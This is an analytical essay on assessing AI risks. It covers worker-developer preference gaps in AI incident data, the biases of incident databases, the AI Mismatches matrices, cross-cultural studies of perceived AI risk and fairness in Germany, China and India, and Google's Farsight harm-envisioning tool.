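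### How a gap in ratings becomes the developers' responsibility

The paper gives an example. Suppose workers rate a task at 2.4 on a scale from practical (1) to imaginative (5), and developers rate it at 4.3. The midpoint is 3, so workers want a practical system and developers want an imaginative one. The gap is 1.9, well above the 0.5 threshold at which the researchers consider the two groups misaligned. If an AI system then causes an incident by being too imaginative at this task, the researchers attribute the mismatch to developers. If developers had also wanted a practical system, the researchers would have attributed it to other causes.

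Less extreme ratings are harder to classify. If workers rate a task at 1.8 and developers at 2.6, the gap of 0.8 exceeds the threshold even though both groups want a practical system. Under the paper's written rule, developers are responsible only if they preferred the opposite trait. It is unclear whether this rule or the threshold decided such cases.

The 0.5-point threshold is also low for this purpose. Ranjit and colleagues applied it to averages across all the tasks in a sector and also tested for statistical significance. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues applied it to single tasks, for which the survey required only three raters from each group. Ratings from two people in the same group typically differed by a point or more. With that much variation, the averages of three workers and three developers would differ by more than 0.5 about half the time, even if the two groups held identical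 views. Some of the gaps counted against developers are therefore probably noise.

### Which traits and sectors stand out

In 58.8% of the mismatched task occurrences, the AI was basic when workers wanted it to be precise. In 26.9%, it was too simple when they wanted insight, and in 24.1%, it treated everyone alike when they wanted it to adapt to the individual. One occurrence can involve several traits.

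The share of incidents with a mismatch ranged from 81% in data analysis to 97% in law. The sectors differed more in the kind of mismatch. In law, the most common mismatch was an imaginative system where lawyers wanted a practical one, usually because the system had invented court cases. For example, a South African legal team found that Legal Genius, a tool supposedly trained on South African precedents, had put non-existent cases into an urgent court filing.

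In human resources, systems made fast decisions that nobody could explain or challenge. The software Amazon used to manage drivers in its Flex delivery programme dismissed them largely for lateness, without allowing for traffic or weather. In education, systems handled only routine work when teachers needed help with more complex tasks.

The share of problems caused by fast AI shrank over the years, while the share caused by imaginative AI grew after 2022, when generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) came into wide use. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues suggest that progress in making AI explainable may account for the decline in fast AI's share. A change in the mix of incidents could also explain it. If more incidents involve chatbots, those involving unexplained decisions by scoring software will make up a smaller share of the total even if they are just as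 common as before.

### Whether the mismatches caused the incidents

GPT-5 read the news reports about each incident and assessed every trait. The researchers counted a mismatch as a cause if GPT-5 judged that the AI had shown a trait when the worker needed the opposite and that the incident would not have happened without that trait, and if the surveyed workers had preferred the opposite trait.

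Two researchers reviewed the model's answers for 100 incidents. Their consensus closely matched the model's answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 (a measure of agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect). The researchers read the same news reports and could see the model's answers, so the agreement shows that they found those answers reasonable, but not what would have happened with a different system. That is rarely possible to determine from a news report.

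The survey's wording almost settles the second question for the most common trait. It describes a basic system as "fast and simple even if less perfect" and its opposite as "highly skilled and precise". Whenever an AI system makes a damaging mistake, a more skilled one would probably not have made it, so the mismatch between basic and precise would turn up in most incidents, whatever the developers intended. People also seldom report that a system harmed them by giving clear reasons, which explains why the researchers found no incidents in which an AI system was too explainable.

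The selection of cases also pushed the figure up. The researchers used GPT-5 to match incidents to tasks, and kept a task only if GPT-5 classified the AI's use in it as the main source of the incident. The 83% was therefore calculated without the cases where AI played a smaller part.

The study also has no comparison group. Workers might find most AI tools too basic, including those that never cause an incident. If 80% of uneventful uses also involved a mismatch, then finding one in 83% of incidents would be very weak evidence about what causes them. The researchers would need to rate a sample of uneventful uses in the same way.

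The survey allows a rough test of the theory that disagreement between workers and developers leads to incidents. If the theory is right, the traits they disagree about most should cause many incidents. Workers and developers disagreed much more about politeness than about basic versus precise, which was among the four smallest gaps in the human ratings. Yet excessive politeness featured in only 0.4% of the mismatched occurrences, while basic versus precise featured in more than half. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues reply that harm from an overly agreeable system may take time to appear and may not be newsworthy. That is plausible, but it would also mean that the incidents cannot confirm the theory for politeness.

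The attribution to developers is weaker still, because the 197 developers did not build the systems involved. Ranjit and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The developers used AI at least weekly and mostly worked in software, data or IT. Their answers may show what people in these jobs tend to favour, but not what Amazon's engineers chose or why.

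There is better evidence about Amazon, where an engineer told Bloomberg that people inside the company considered Flex a great success "whose benefits far outweigh the collateral damage". This suggests that the company knew about the harm and accepted it, so asking human resources staff which traits they wanted might not have changed much. The people harmed were also drivers, and the survey did not collect their preferences about this task.

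The invented court cases fit the theory less well, because a legal tool can make up a precedent even if everyone who worked on it wanted accuracy. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge that systems sometimes lack the traits their developers intended. The design mistake in such cases is relying on a model for something it cannot do well enough, which has little to do with how much developers value imagination.

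### What gets into an incident database

Public AI incident databases contain only a small and unusual selection of the harm that AI does. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six conditions that an incident must meet to appear in one. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise it as an AI failure, and a record has to survive. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must collect the report, and the incident must fit the database's definition. If half of the remaining cases met each successive condition, one in 64 would appear in a database.

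An invented court case easily meets these conditions. The opposing lawyer cannot find it, the judge describes the problem in a public ruling, and a journalist writes about it. But if the essay tool from the first section gave harsher comments to pupils who learned English as a second language, the harm could continue for years without anyone reporting it. No pupil sees the comments that others receive, and a teacher may assume that the essays were worse. Law may therefore be prominent among the workplace incidents as much because courts expose errors as because of the legal software itself.

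*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, similarly warns that incident reports favour sudden, legally visible events and undercount harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), public incident databases also overrepresent large companies in the English-speaking world. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9% of incidents in AIAAIC, another public database, came from the United States and 6.5% from the United Kingdom. The survey of workers and developers was also entirely American, and people elsewhere may want different things from AI.

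Trends over time are especially hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that people report more incidents when AI attracts more public attention, and that individual incidents may get less coverage as the technology becomes routine. The growth in generative AI incidents after 2022 probably reflects real failures, but also journalists' interest in them. Counting the news reports attached to an incident doesn't help much, because Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that one prolific contributor often submits many of them. One contributor described stopping the search for articles when new ones no longer added anything or when time ran out.

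The databases also lack much of the detail that investigators need. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), they mostly hold high-level information, which is enough to sort incidents into types and spot trends but not to identify causes. Official reports could eventually provide this detail. A draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers committed them to giving the authorities the chain of events behind a serious incident and an analysis of its root cause. Investigators might learn from such reports who at a company chose speed over explanation, and whether anybody objected.

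Incident databases are much better at showing that a type of failure can happen than at showing how common it is or who caused it. Knowing that a failure can happen is useful at the design stage, so some software shows designers past incidents. AI tools have produced fake court cases so many times that a team building a legal tool cannot reasonably leave this off its list of risks.

### Comparing what a task needs with what a model can do

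Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, use past cases to help teams judge an idea before building it. They define a mismatch as a gap between the performance a task needs and the performance a model can realistically reach. They argue that some ideas are flawed from the start and that a team can often discover this before writing any code.

They developed the method from 774 cases, but only 261 of these involved harm. The others were 64 widely used applications, such as voice assistants, and 449 case studies from industry. They left out deliberate misuse, such as identity theft. Five researchers labelled the factors behind each case and discussed them weekly for a year, and ended up with seven matrices. Each is a grid of three by three cells that compares two judgements:

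| Matrix | What the team compares |
|---|---|
| Required performance | The performance the task needs, and the performance the team can expect |
| Disparate performance | How unequally the model will perform for different groups, and how much that matters |
| Cost of errors | Expected performance, and how serious the errors would be |
| Data quality | How good the data is, and how much poor data the task can tolerate |
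| Model unobservables | How important the information missing from the data is, and how much its absence affects performance |
| Expectation of errors | How often users expect errors, and how many they can tolerate |
| Error detection and mitigation | How easily people can spot errors, and how much work it takes to deal with them |

The first three are the main ones, and the others help a team fill them in. For example, data quality affects what performance to expect.

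Saxena and colleagues illustrate the required performance matrix with two systems from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports suspected child abuse to the county's hotline, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates how likely the child is to enter foster care within two years. Above a certain score, staff must take the case forward unless a supervisor overrides the tool. The task needs excellent performance because a false alarm can contribute to separating a family that has done nothing wrong, and a missed case can end in a child's death. But the tool relies on government records that are sparse, often out of date and biased by earlier decisions about poor families and ethnic minorities. The researchers expect no more than moderate performance from such data, so the tool falls in a high-risk part of the matrix.

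The county's other system, Hello Baby, uses similar records to make a similar prediction, estimating how likely a newborn is to enter foster care by the age of three. The county does something far less drastic with this prediction. It offers the family support, which the family can decline. A false alarm means that some parents hear about services they don't need, and families the system misses can still use the services that are open to everyone. The data allows only moderate performance, but that is enough for this task.

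The example shows that a team can reduce a risk by choosing a use in which mistakes matter less, without improving the model.

As with ordinary risk matrices, two teams could put the same idea in different cells, because "moderate" and "excellent" have no fixed meaning. A placement can also go out of date. In another of the researchers' examples, a bot at Gizmodo, a technology website, published an error-filled chronological list of Star Wars films and series. The researchers wrote that language models lacked the understanding of time this requires, but current models can easily get such a list right. Better models would improve the Allegheny screening tool less, because they cannot recover facts about a family that nobody recorded.

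### Whether the method changes decisions

The evidence in *AI Mismatches* comes from three comparisons like the one from Allegheny County, covering six systems in all. The researchers already knew which systems had caused trouble when they placed them on the matrices, so the comparisons show that the matrices can describe a failure, but not that a team would have predicted it. The researchers also got feedback from about 20 academics, five data scientists and three designers, but no company used the matrices to decide on a real project. Allegheny County looked for a less risky use of prediction only after the screening tool had drawn heavy criticism, and it did so without the matrices.

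The same research group came closer to testing a decision in a study of a related tool. *Making the Right Thing* (Jung, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) asked 15 professionals in four teams to play colleagues at a fictional education company and assess six ideas for AI products. Each person answered 15 questions about an idea's value, cost, technical feasibility and possible harm, and the team then placed the idea on a grid of risk and benefit. The recruitment material did not mention ethics, so the study should not have attracted only people who already cared about it.

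All four teams rated a system that grades teachers' performance and one that watches pupils' faces and posture for signs of cheating as high-risk and low-benefit, even though they thought school administrators might benefit from grading teachers. The teams also changed some ideas instead of just accepting or rejecting them. For example, one participant suggested that an essay-marking system give teachers example essays for comparison instead of scores.

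This is encouraging, but no team did the exercise without the questions and the grid, so experienced professionals might have rejected the same two ideas anyway. Jung and colleagues had also based the high-risk ideas on an incident database, which made them easier to recognise as bad, and nobody's budget or job depended on the answer.

In the discussions afterwards, most participants said they had no say in which new products their employers would build. Those who did have a say reported that board members or investors often overrode the final choice in favour of more ambitious and riskier ideas. A team may therefore have to build an idea it placed in the worst corner of the grid.

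## How culture changes what people count as a risk from AI

People in Germany, China or India may see different dangers in AI than the American workers and developers in the survey about AI at work. Such differences affect the first two steps of an assessment, noticing a risk and rating it as worth acting on, because a team is unlikely to list a harm that none of its members considers harmful.

Researchers in several countries have studied how people judge software that decides who gets a loan. German and Chinese participants disagreed about whether it would be good at all. Americans had to choose between its accuracy and its fairness. Experts on India described lending apps that misjudge people in ways an American test would not detect.

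### Two theories of why people fear different things

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people fear the dangers that help them defend their preferred way of life. They classified ways of life by how much control the group has over its members ("group") and how far rank and role determine what each person may do ("grid"). People who want close communities without ranks tend to fear pollution and nuclear accidents, since these dangers are a reason to restrain big business. People who favour free markets or established authority tend to play the same dangers down, because taking them seriously would justify interfering with markets or authority.

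An egalitarian assessing lending software might first ask whether it refuses poor applicants more often. A believer in free competition might worry more that regulators will ban a tool that gets people loans faster. Both can have their facts right and still list different risks.

Douglas and Wildavsky were mainly explaining arguments among Americans. Every country contains several ways of life in their sense, so a way of life is not the same as a nationality.

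Psychologists looked instead at the hazards themselves. In the late 1970s Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to rate activities and technologies on several scales, a method now called the psychometric model. Two groups of characteristics stood out, *dread* and *unfamiliarity*. Dread is highest for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and forced on people. Unfamiliarity is highest for hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to take effect. Nuclear power scores high on both and bicycles low on both, which helps explain why people's fears often don't match the number of deaths. Lending software is new, its workings are hidden and applicants cannot control it, so it could worry people whatever their way of life.

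Critics of Douglas and Wildavsky, such as the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, objected that people's worldviews explain only a modest part of the variation in what they fear. If a measure of worldview correlates at 0.3 with fear of a technology, it accounts for 9% of the variation in that fear (0.3² = 0.09). Others found the theory circular, because a researcher can infer people's way of life from their fears and then use that way of life to explain the same fears. Slovic and the legal scholar Dan Kahan later combined the two theories by proposing that worldviews influence which hazards people dread.

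A weak influence on individuals can still produce a clear difference between the averages of two groups. So the objection shows that culture is a poor predictor of what one person fears, but it does not refute Douglas and Wildavsky.

### What people from Germany and China expected and feared

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, used the psychometric approach to compare members of the public, not developers, with 52 participants from Germany and 60 from China. They recruited participants through their own social networks, so most were young and well educated. The median age was 25 in the German group and 28 in the Chinese group.

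The researchers wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do or be within ten years, such as "creates many jobs" and "considers humans as a threat". Each participant rated a random 15 of them on how likely each was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how good or bad it would be overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100% to +100%, where 0 is neutral.

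| Average over all scenarios | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | +22.2% | +11.9% |
| Personal risk | +18.4% | +3.5% |
| Benefit | +7.1% | +21.5% |
| Overall value | −11.9% | +19.7% |

The difference in likelihood could be due to chance, but the other three were statistically significant.

Brauner and colleagues then calculated how ratings of risk and benefit related to a scenario's overall value. Ten extra points of risk lowered the value by 3.4 points in the German group and 4.6 in the Chinese group, while ten extra points of benefit raised it by about 7 and 5 points respectively. The German participants saw more risk, but it would be too simple to call them more risk-averse, because they gave risk less than half the weight they gave benefit, whereas the Chinese participants weighed the two almost equally.

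The formulas also predict different overall values for a scenario rated neutral on both risk and benefit, about −10% in Germany and +10% in China. Putting the average Chinese ratings of risk and benefit into the German formula gives about +4%, roughly halfway between the actual German and Chinese averages. This suggests that different views of risk and benefit explain only about half of the gap.

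Brauner and colleagues suggest that trust in government may explain some of the remaining difference, since other studies have linked such trust to favourable views of AI. But they did not measure it, and different habits in answering questionnaires could have a similar effect. The two groups did not differ significantly on a standard questionnaire about general attitudes to AI, which the same participants also completed. An earlier comparison the researchers cite found that Chinese participants accepted AI more readily than Germans but did not fear it less.

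### The loan decision

One of the statements was that AI "decides who gets an important financial loan". The two groups disagreed on all four ratings:

| AI decides who gets an important loan | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | +57.6% | −23.8% |
| Personal risk | +27.3% | −19.0% |
| Benefit | −21.2% | +62.5% |
| Overall value | −27.3% | +23.8% |

The German participants expected this to happen and disliked it, while the Chinese participants thought it unlikely but would have welcomed it. The researchers did not ask why. Perhaps the Germans imagined a refusal that nobody at the bank could explain, and the Chinese participants imagined a quick decision that did not depend on knowing the manager. A bank that consulted only people like the German participants would probably put "the software decides alone" near the top of its list of risks, while a bank that consulted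 only people like the Chinese participants might list it as a benefit.

The figures for single scenarios are less reliable than the averages over all 71, because only about nine people in each group rated each scenario. Some single-scenario results look like noise or misunderstanding. For example, the Germans gave their highest risk rating, +83.3%, to the statement that AI "increases social justice".

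The Chinese participants saw more risk than the Germans in criminals misusing AI. All of the Chinese participants who rated this scenario gave it the maximum risk, compared with an average of +40% among the Germans. Both groups considered it risky for AI to supervise their private lives (+72.7% in Germany, +40.0% in China), and the Chinese participants rated this the least beneficial of all the scenarios. A company that assumed Chinese customers do not mind surveillance would have misjudged these participants. The two groups also largely agreed on which scenarios were better than others, with a correlation of 0.63 between their ratings of overall value.

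### Why a national average is a poor guide to a person

For *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) also surveyed the public: 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. The researchers started from a theory in cultural psychology that people with an *independent* view of the self see themselves as separate from their surroundings and able to shape them, while people with an *interdependent* view see themselves as connected to their surroundings and adjust to them. The researchers expected people with an independent view to want control over AI and people with an interdependent view to want a connection with it.

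Each participant read about one future system, such as an AI that manages a home or monitors endangered species. They rated how important it was for people to control it and to feel connected to it, and then described their ideal AI by choosing between nine pairs of features. These are the shares that chose four of the features:

| The ideal AI ... | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
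|---|---|---|---|
| has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| also needs care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| interacts with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

An American team might list "the assistant behaves as if it had feelings" as a risk, though most of the Chinese respondents surveyed by Ge and colleagues wanted an AI that has feelings. But the survey asked people about their ideal AI, not about harms. Someone can want an affectionate assistant and still be harmed by becoming dependent on it, so a team should not remove a risk from its list just because users like the feature that causes it.

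Individuals also differed widely. Cultural group explained 17% of the variation in how much people valued connection and only 5% of the variation in how much they valued control. On the five-point scale for control, the European American average was 0.49 points above the Chinese one, while individual answers typically differed from the overall average by almost a full point. If the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen European American would value control more than a randomly chosen Chinese respondent about 65% of the time. The published differences imply that Chinese respondents rated control about 3.7 out of 5 on average, so they considered it important too.

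Age and sex, rather than culture, may explain some of the gap. The Chinese respondents were nearly nine years younger than the European Americans on average, and 70% of them were men, compared with 46% of the European Americans. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 20 countries in which age, sex and education were the main explanations for people's views of AI. The African Americans' answers mostly fell between those of the other two groups, so "American" is too broad a category.

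### AI practitioners and the American public

Views can also differ by occupation within one country. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) put the same questions to the public and to people who work on AI, all in the United States. After removing inattentive respondents, they had answers from 516 members of the public, 607 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling data) and 140 AI practitioners.

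Respondents picked the five values they considered most important from a list of 12. Among the public, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. When both groups rated values for particular systems, such as software that predicts whether a loan applicant will repay, practitioners considered most of the values less important than the public did.

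Jakesch and colleagues also made people choose between values. Most preferred privacy to performance, but the public was split almost evenly between performance and fairness. Respondents as a whole leaned towards fairness for the bank's software and towards performance for software that diagnoses disease. This seems reasonable, since an accurate diagnosis helps the patient, but an accurate prediction that someone will not repay mainly helps the bank.

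Politics and demographics explained part of the gap between how practitioners and the public rated values. Of the practitioners, 52% called themselves liberal, compared with 26% of the public, and this explained about 27% of the difference in how they valued fairness. Women and Black respondents rated most values as more important than others did, and their underrepresentation among practitioners explained about 15% of practitioners' lower ratings. Surprisingly, people who reported experiences of discrimination did not rate fairness as more important than others did.

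These practitioners seem to have cared more about fairness than the IBM developers did, perhaps because the survey asked first about AI in general rather than their own products. Most had also responded to an open call on Twitter, which probably attracted people interested in ethics. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), a follow-up with practitioners who work on AI agents, points out that the survey recorded which values people chose but not how they reasoned about them.

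### What an American fairness test misses in India

Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, interviewed neither a sample of the public nor developers as such. Their 36 interviewees were researchers, activists, lawyers and other experts with at least ten years' experience of social justice work or of working with marginalised communities, mostly in India. The researchers also studied news reports and policy documents about AI systems in use there. They concluded that common ways of testing whether software is fair depend on assumptions that often fail in India:

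| Assumption | What the researchers found in India | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| The data represents the people whom the system will judge | About half the population had no internet access at the time | The system works best for middle-class men, who leave the most data |
| Each phone number or account belongs to one person | Women often borrow phones, and many people change numbers or use several SIM cards | The system attributes one person's behaviour to another |
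| Race and gender are the main groups to check | Caste and religion matter too, and a surname can reveal both | The system discriminates by caste although nobody entered anyone's caste |
| People who are harmed can complain | Complaint channels are often missing or unsuitable, and AI systems have replaced local staff who used to help | A family's welfare payments stop, and nobody can tell them why |

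Lending apps show how several of these assumptions can fail together. Some popular apps treated calling one's parents daily, having more than 58 phone contacts or playing car-racing games as signs of good credit. One interviewee had found that women often took out loans in male relatives' names to avoid bias against women, and then repaid the money. Suppose a lender has 100 repaid loans in men's names, and women took out 30 of them. Software trained on these records will attribute all 100 repayments to men. A fairness test that compares men with women will not reveal the error, because it uses the same names.

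Clues to a person's background may also mean different things in different places. In American cities, a postcode often indicates race because of past segregation, whereas a single Indian postcode can contain both slums and expensive houses. Even within India, a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but a sign of wealth in a village.

Other harms would not appear on a list of unequal error rates. Apps that map unsafe areas, partly to protect women, relied on reports from middle-class users. Interviewees worried that these users tended to mark the neighbourhoods of Muslims and of Dalits (the people whom the caste system treats as lowest) as unsafe, which could bring heavier policing. Some cities gave sanitation workers, many of them Dalits, trackers with cameras and microphones. Some of the women avoided using the toilet because they feared the camera would record them.

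Fairness can also mean different things in different cultures. *Equal opportunity*, a common measure rooted in American law, requires, for example, that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of approval whatever their group. India's constitution also provides for *reservations*, quotas of places for disadvantaged groups at universities and elsewhere. University admissions software could meet the American standard and still leave the reserved places unfilled.

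Like the incident databases, the interviews show which harms occur but not how often, since the researchers chose people who work on such problems. They are still useful because a design team cannot test for caste bias until someone has identified it as a risk.

Hiring local engineers may not be enough to bring affected communities' views of risk into the design stage. Nearly all the interviewees said that AI developers, including Indian ones, were remote from the communities their systems affected, and several described India's AI engineers as largely men from privileged castes and classes.

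### Developers who build for users outside the West

For *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten AI developers and seven domain experts (people who knew the users and the field) from eight non-profit projects in health, farming, education and law. The projects operated in seven countries, including Colombia and Kenya, but all except one worked at least partly in India. The study therefore describes development outside the West and does not compare developers across countries.

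The teams worked hard on accuracy and obvious dangers. Several of these dangers were specific to a place or language. For example, a chatbot for Indian community health workers refuses questions about the sex of an unborn baby, because India made revealing it illegal to prevent families from aborting girls. A team in a country where parents routinely learn the sex from a scan would have little reason to think of this risk.

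A veterinary chatbot recommended treatments for goats when farmers asked about lambs, because the Tamil words for the two animals are similar. One developer warned that a model's safeguards can fail in languages its makers did not test. This is especially worrying for suicide, because people in some cultures mention it only through metaphors that the model may not recognise.

Domain experts were important for finding such problems. In some projects they read daily logs of conversations and told the developers what had gone wrong. Fixing the problems depended on money. The veterinary project tried adding dialect words for symptoms such as fever to the model's instructions, but the list kept growing, and the team eventually asked farmers to use standard Tamil. A better-funded farming project compiled a glossary of words from Bhojpuri, a regional language, so that its system could translate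 them into Hindi.

The teams paid less attention to less obvious harms. Varuvel Dennison and colleagues report that biases related to culture, caste and identity "received no attention" because the teams lacked the time and resources. Sambasivan and colleagues had published their list of such biases five years earlier, and most of the projects served Indian users. The criticism is more credible because two of the four researchers had helped to develop three of the systems and so had little reason to exaggerate it.

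In terms of the five steps, the interviews show that teams noticed many local risks and changed their designs in response, but not how much harm those changes prevented. For caste bias, the process seems to have stopped before anyone tested for it.

### Local values or a common floor

Should a team change its criteria for risk to suit each country, or apply the same minimum standard everywhere?

One argument for adapting risk assessments to different cultures is that nobody can rate how bad a harm is without knowing what people care about. Brauner and colleagues warn that systems built on one culture's assumptions may meet resistance elsewhere or do unintended harm. It also seems fair for the people who bear a risk to have a say in what counts as one.

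In a master's thesis, *Design guidelines to protect stakeholders' values in AI systems*, Amin (2024) tried to do this for software that helps a Japanese life insurer decide whom to insure. Amin supplemented widely used values such as privacy and fairness with four social norms from research on Japan: contributing to the community, wholeness, sincerity and sensitivity. But only the insurer's staff took part in the study, and customers might have had a different idea of what sincerity requires when an insurer turns them down.

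A general problem with adapting AI to local values is that somebody has to decide whose values those are. Douglas and Wildavsky would expect any society to contain several competing views, and the design team may hear only the most powerful group's. If most people at an Indian bank saw nothing wrong with judging applicants by their surnames, adapting the software to their values would take caste bias off the list of risks, and the software would go on refusing Dalit applicants.

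Jakesch and colleagues argue that opinion research can inform ethical decisions but cannot replace ethical reasoning. They suggest that practitioners should have to justify choices that go against widely held preferences, which would still let them override the majority for a good reason.

A company could also use local values as an excuse for lower standards. Several experts told Sambasivan and colleagues that developers treated Indians as test subjects for intrusive or poor-quality products. A lender could cite the Chinese participants' approval of automated loan decisions to justify offering no appeals in China. But those participants approved of the idea in general, and did not say they would accept a mistaken refusal with no way to challenge it.

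A shared minimum standard is meant to prevent this by ruling out some outcomes whatever the local majority thinks. International human rights law is the usual candidate. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) forbids discrimination on grounds that include race, sex, religion, social origin and "birth". Caste is a status acquired at birth, so a team that took the Declaration seriously would test for caste bias in India. On this point the universal standard fits Indian conditions better than an American checklist of race and gender, which leaves caste out.

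The main objection to these minimum standards is that they are Western. The American Anthropological Association raised this concern in 1947, while the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was being drafted. However, the Declaration's drafters included Peng Chun Chang of China, and the Indian delegate Hansa Mehta had "all men" changed to "all human beings" in the first article. Dalit activists have since taken complaints about caste to the United Nations, so people outside the West also use these standards against powerful groups in their own countries.

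Human rights can also protect cultural differences. Help Net Security's *AI security risks are also cultural and developmental* describes a study in which an international group of scholars used human rights law to examine AI. They count it as a harm in itself when a system misrepresents a community's traditions or fails because its designers assumed a reliable internet connection. They argue that existing AI rules often overlook such harms.

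A more practical objection is that rights are too general to design from. A ban on discrimination does not specify whether a bank should equalise approval rates or error rates, or which groups it should compare. Teams need local knowledge to decide. Sambasivan and colleagues seem to want both general principles and local knowledge. They warn against copying Western ideas of fairness everywhere, but they also call for global approaches and accept that only some principles depend on context.

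The two positions conflict less often than they seem to, because many local differences are about facts rather than values. A German and an Indian doctor can agree that aborting girls because of their sex is wrong, but only the Indian doctor has to keep the results of a scan secret. In such cases the team can apply the same standard everywhere and use local knowledge to work out what would violate it.

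Some disagreements about values remain, such as how much of a loan decision to leave to software. Local preferences can reasonably settle these, as long as every applicant can get an explanation and appeal to a person. Even with an average rating of +23.8%, some Chinese applicants may strongly object to the idea, and they need protection as much as the Germans do.

Either approach takes time that the eight non-profit projects did not have. Their teams included people who knew the users well, and caste discrimination was already illegal in India, but neither fact led to a test for caste bias. A funder could change that by paying for the test and making it a condition of the grant.

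## Software that suggests possible harms to people building a prototype

The non-profit teams in the previous section knew their users well but lacked the time to look for less obvious harms. Several research groups have built software to speed up that search. A developer describes a product, and a language model suggests who might use it, whom it might affect and what could go wrong.

Such software can help at the start of the design stage, when a product may be only a *prompt*, the written instructions given to a language model. The essay tool could start as one paragraph instructing a model to act as a writing tutor. An engineer might write that paragraph, but so might a teacher with no experience of assessing risks.

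In experiments, people who used this kind of software listed more harms. There is much less evidence that they made better choices about which harms to act on. None of the main studies followed a real product to see whether its design changed.

### How Farsight works

Farsight, a tool from researchers at Google, adds warnings to the program in which a developer writes prompts. To find out what would be useful, the researchers first interviewed ten Google employees with experience of writing prompts (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024, *FARSIGHT*). Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually considered harms while writing a prompt, but none of the six without it did. One engineer avoided compliance checklists unless they were compulsory, so the researchers wanted the warnings to appear where people already worked.

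The tool works in five steps:

1. The developer runs a prompt. Farsight turns the text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of more than 3,000 news reports from the AI Incident Database.
2. A symbol above the prompt shows how many reports are similar to it. The more there are, the more conspicuous the symbol becomes.
3. If the developer clicks on the symbol, a sidebar opens with the headlines of up to 30 similar reports. It also shows possible uses of the product, each with one possible harm. A language model writes these and sorts the uses into intended uses, high-stakes uses (in medicine or law, for example) and misuse.
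4. Another click opens a larger window with a short summary of the product, which the developer corrects if necessary. The model then builds a tree that branches from the product to its uses, from each use to the stakeholders, and from each stakeholder to possible harms.
5. The developer edits the tree, deletes suggestions that make no sense, adds new ones, rates the severity of the harms and exports the result.

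The symbol measures how closely a prompt resembles past news, and this similarity is only loosely related to risk. A dangerous new idea may cause no warning because it resembles few reports. In the paper's worked example, a prompt for a writing tutor brings up articles that are mostly about students cheating with AI, although the user is a teacher who wants help with marking.

The model's own suggestions fit the product better. For the writing tutor, it suggests that teachers might use the tool to comment on students' work, and students might then feel they were not getting personal feedback. The teacher in the example abandons the project after considering this and other harms, but she is fictional, so her decision is not evidence that Farsight changes what people build.

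The suggestions can also be repetitive. One published tree, for software that detects toxic comments, lists at least eight groups who might "feel frustrated or anxious", including advertisers, abusive customers and potential terrorists. PaLM 2, a model from 2023, generated the tree, and newer models would probably do better.

### The experiment with 42 Google employees

Wang and colleagues tested whether people who had used Farsight became better at thinking of harms without it. Half of the 42 participants were software engineers, and the rest included product managers and linguists.

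Each participant first had up to ten minutes to list, without help, the possible harms of a feature that shortens emails. They then spent up to 25 minutes doing the same for the software that detects toxic comments, this time with one of three aids. One group had the full version of Farsight, another a lighter version without the tree, and the third a written guide that combined Microsoft's instructions for thinking through harms with a catalogue of 20 types of harm. Finally, everyone listed the harms of a feature that summarises articles, again without help. This feature is similar to the email one, so the researchers could compare the two lists.

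| Aid (14 people each) | Average change in the number of harms people listed without help |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight, lighter version | +3.00 |
| Written guide | −0.14 |

Across all the tasks, participants wrote 154 lists containing 989 harms, or about six per list, so two or three more is a considerable gain. The published test only compares each group's change with zero, but the difference between Farsight and the guide is probably too large to be due to chance, while the difference between the two versions of Farsight could easily be. The paper's discussion describes the full version as more effective on every measure, but the lighter version did slightly better on this one.

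The results may understate how useful the guide is. Three people listed fewer harms after reading it, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the effort had tired them. The guide would also tire developers who are short of time, so Farsight has a real advantage in being less tiring.

Two thirds of the participants stayed for another task, in which they used a different aid to assess a maths tutor. They listed about four more harms with either version of Farsight than with the guide. This increase is less impressive than the improvement in their unaided lists, because participants using Farsight could keep the harms that the model had written.

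At first, most participants looked for harms by asking how the feature could fail, as an engineer would in FMEA. After using any of the aids, more of them started with who would use the feature and for what, and this shift was largest with the full version of Farsight. Farsight also made people think more about indirect stakeholders and about harms that lead to other harms. When the model suggested that a personnel department might screen job applicants with the toxicity detector, one participant realised that the detector was more likely to reject people from under-represented groups, which would undermine the company's efforts to hire them.

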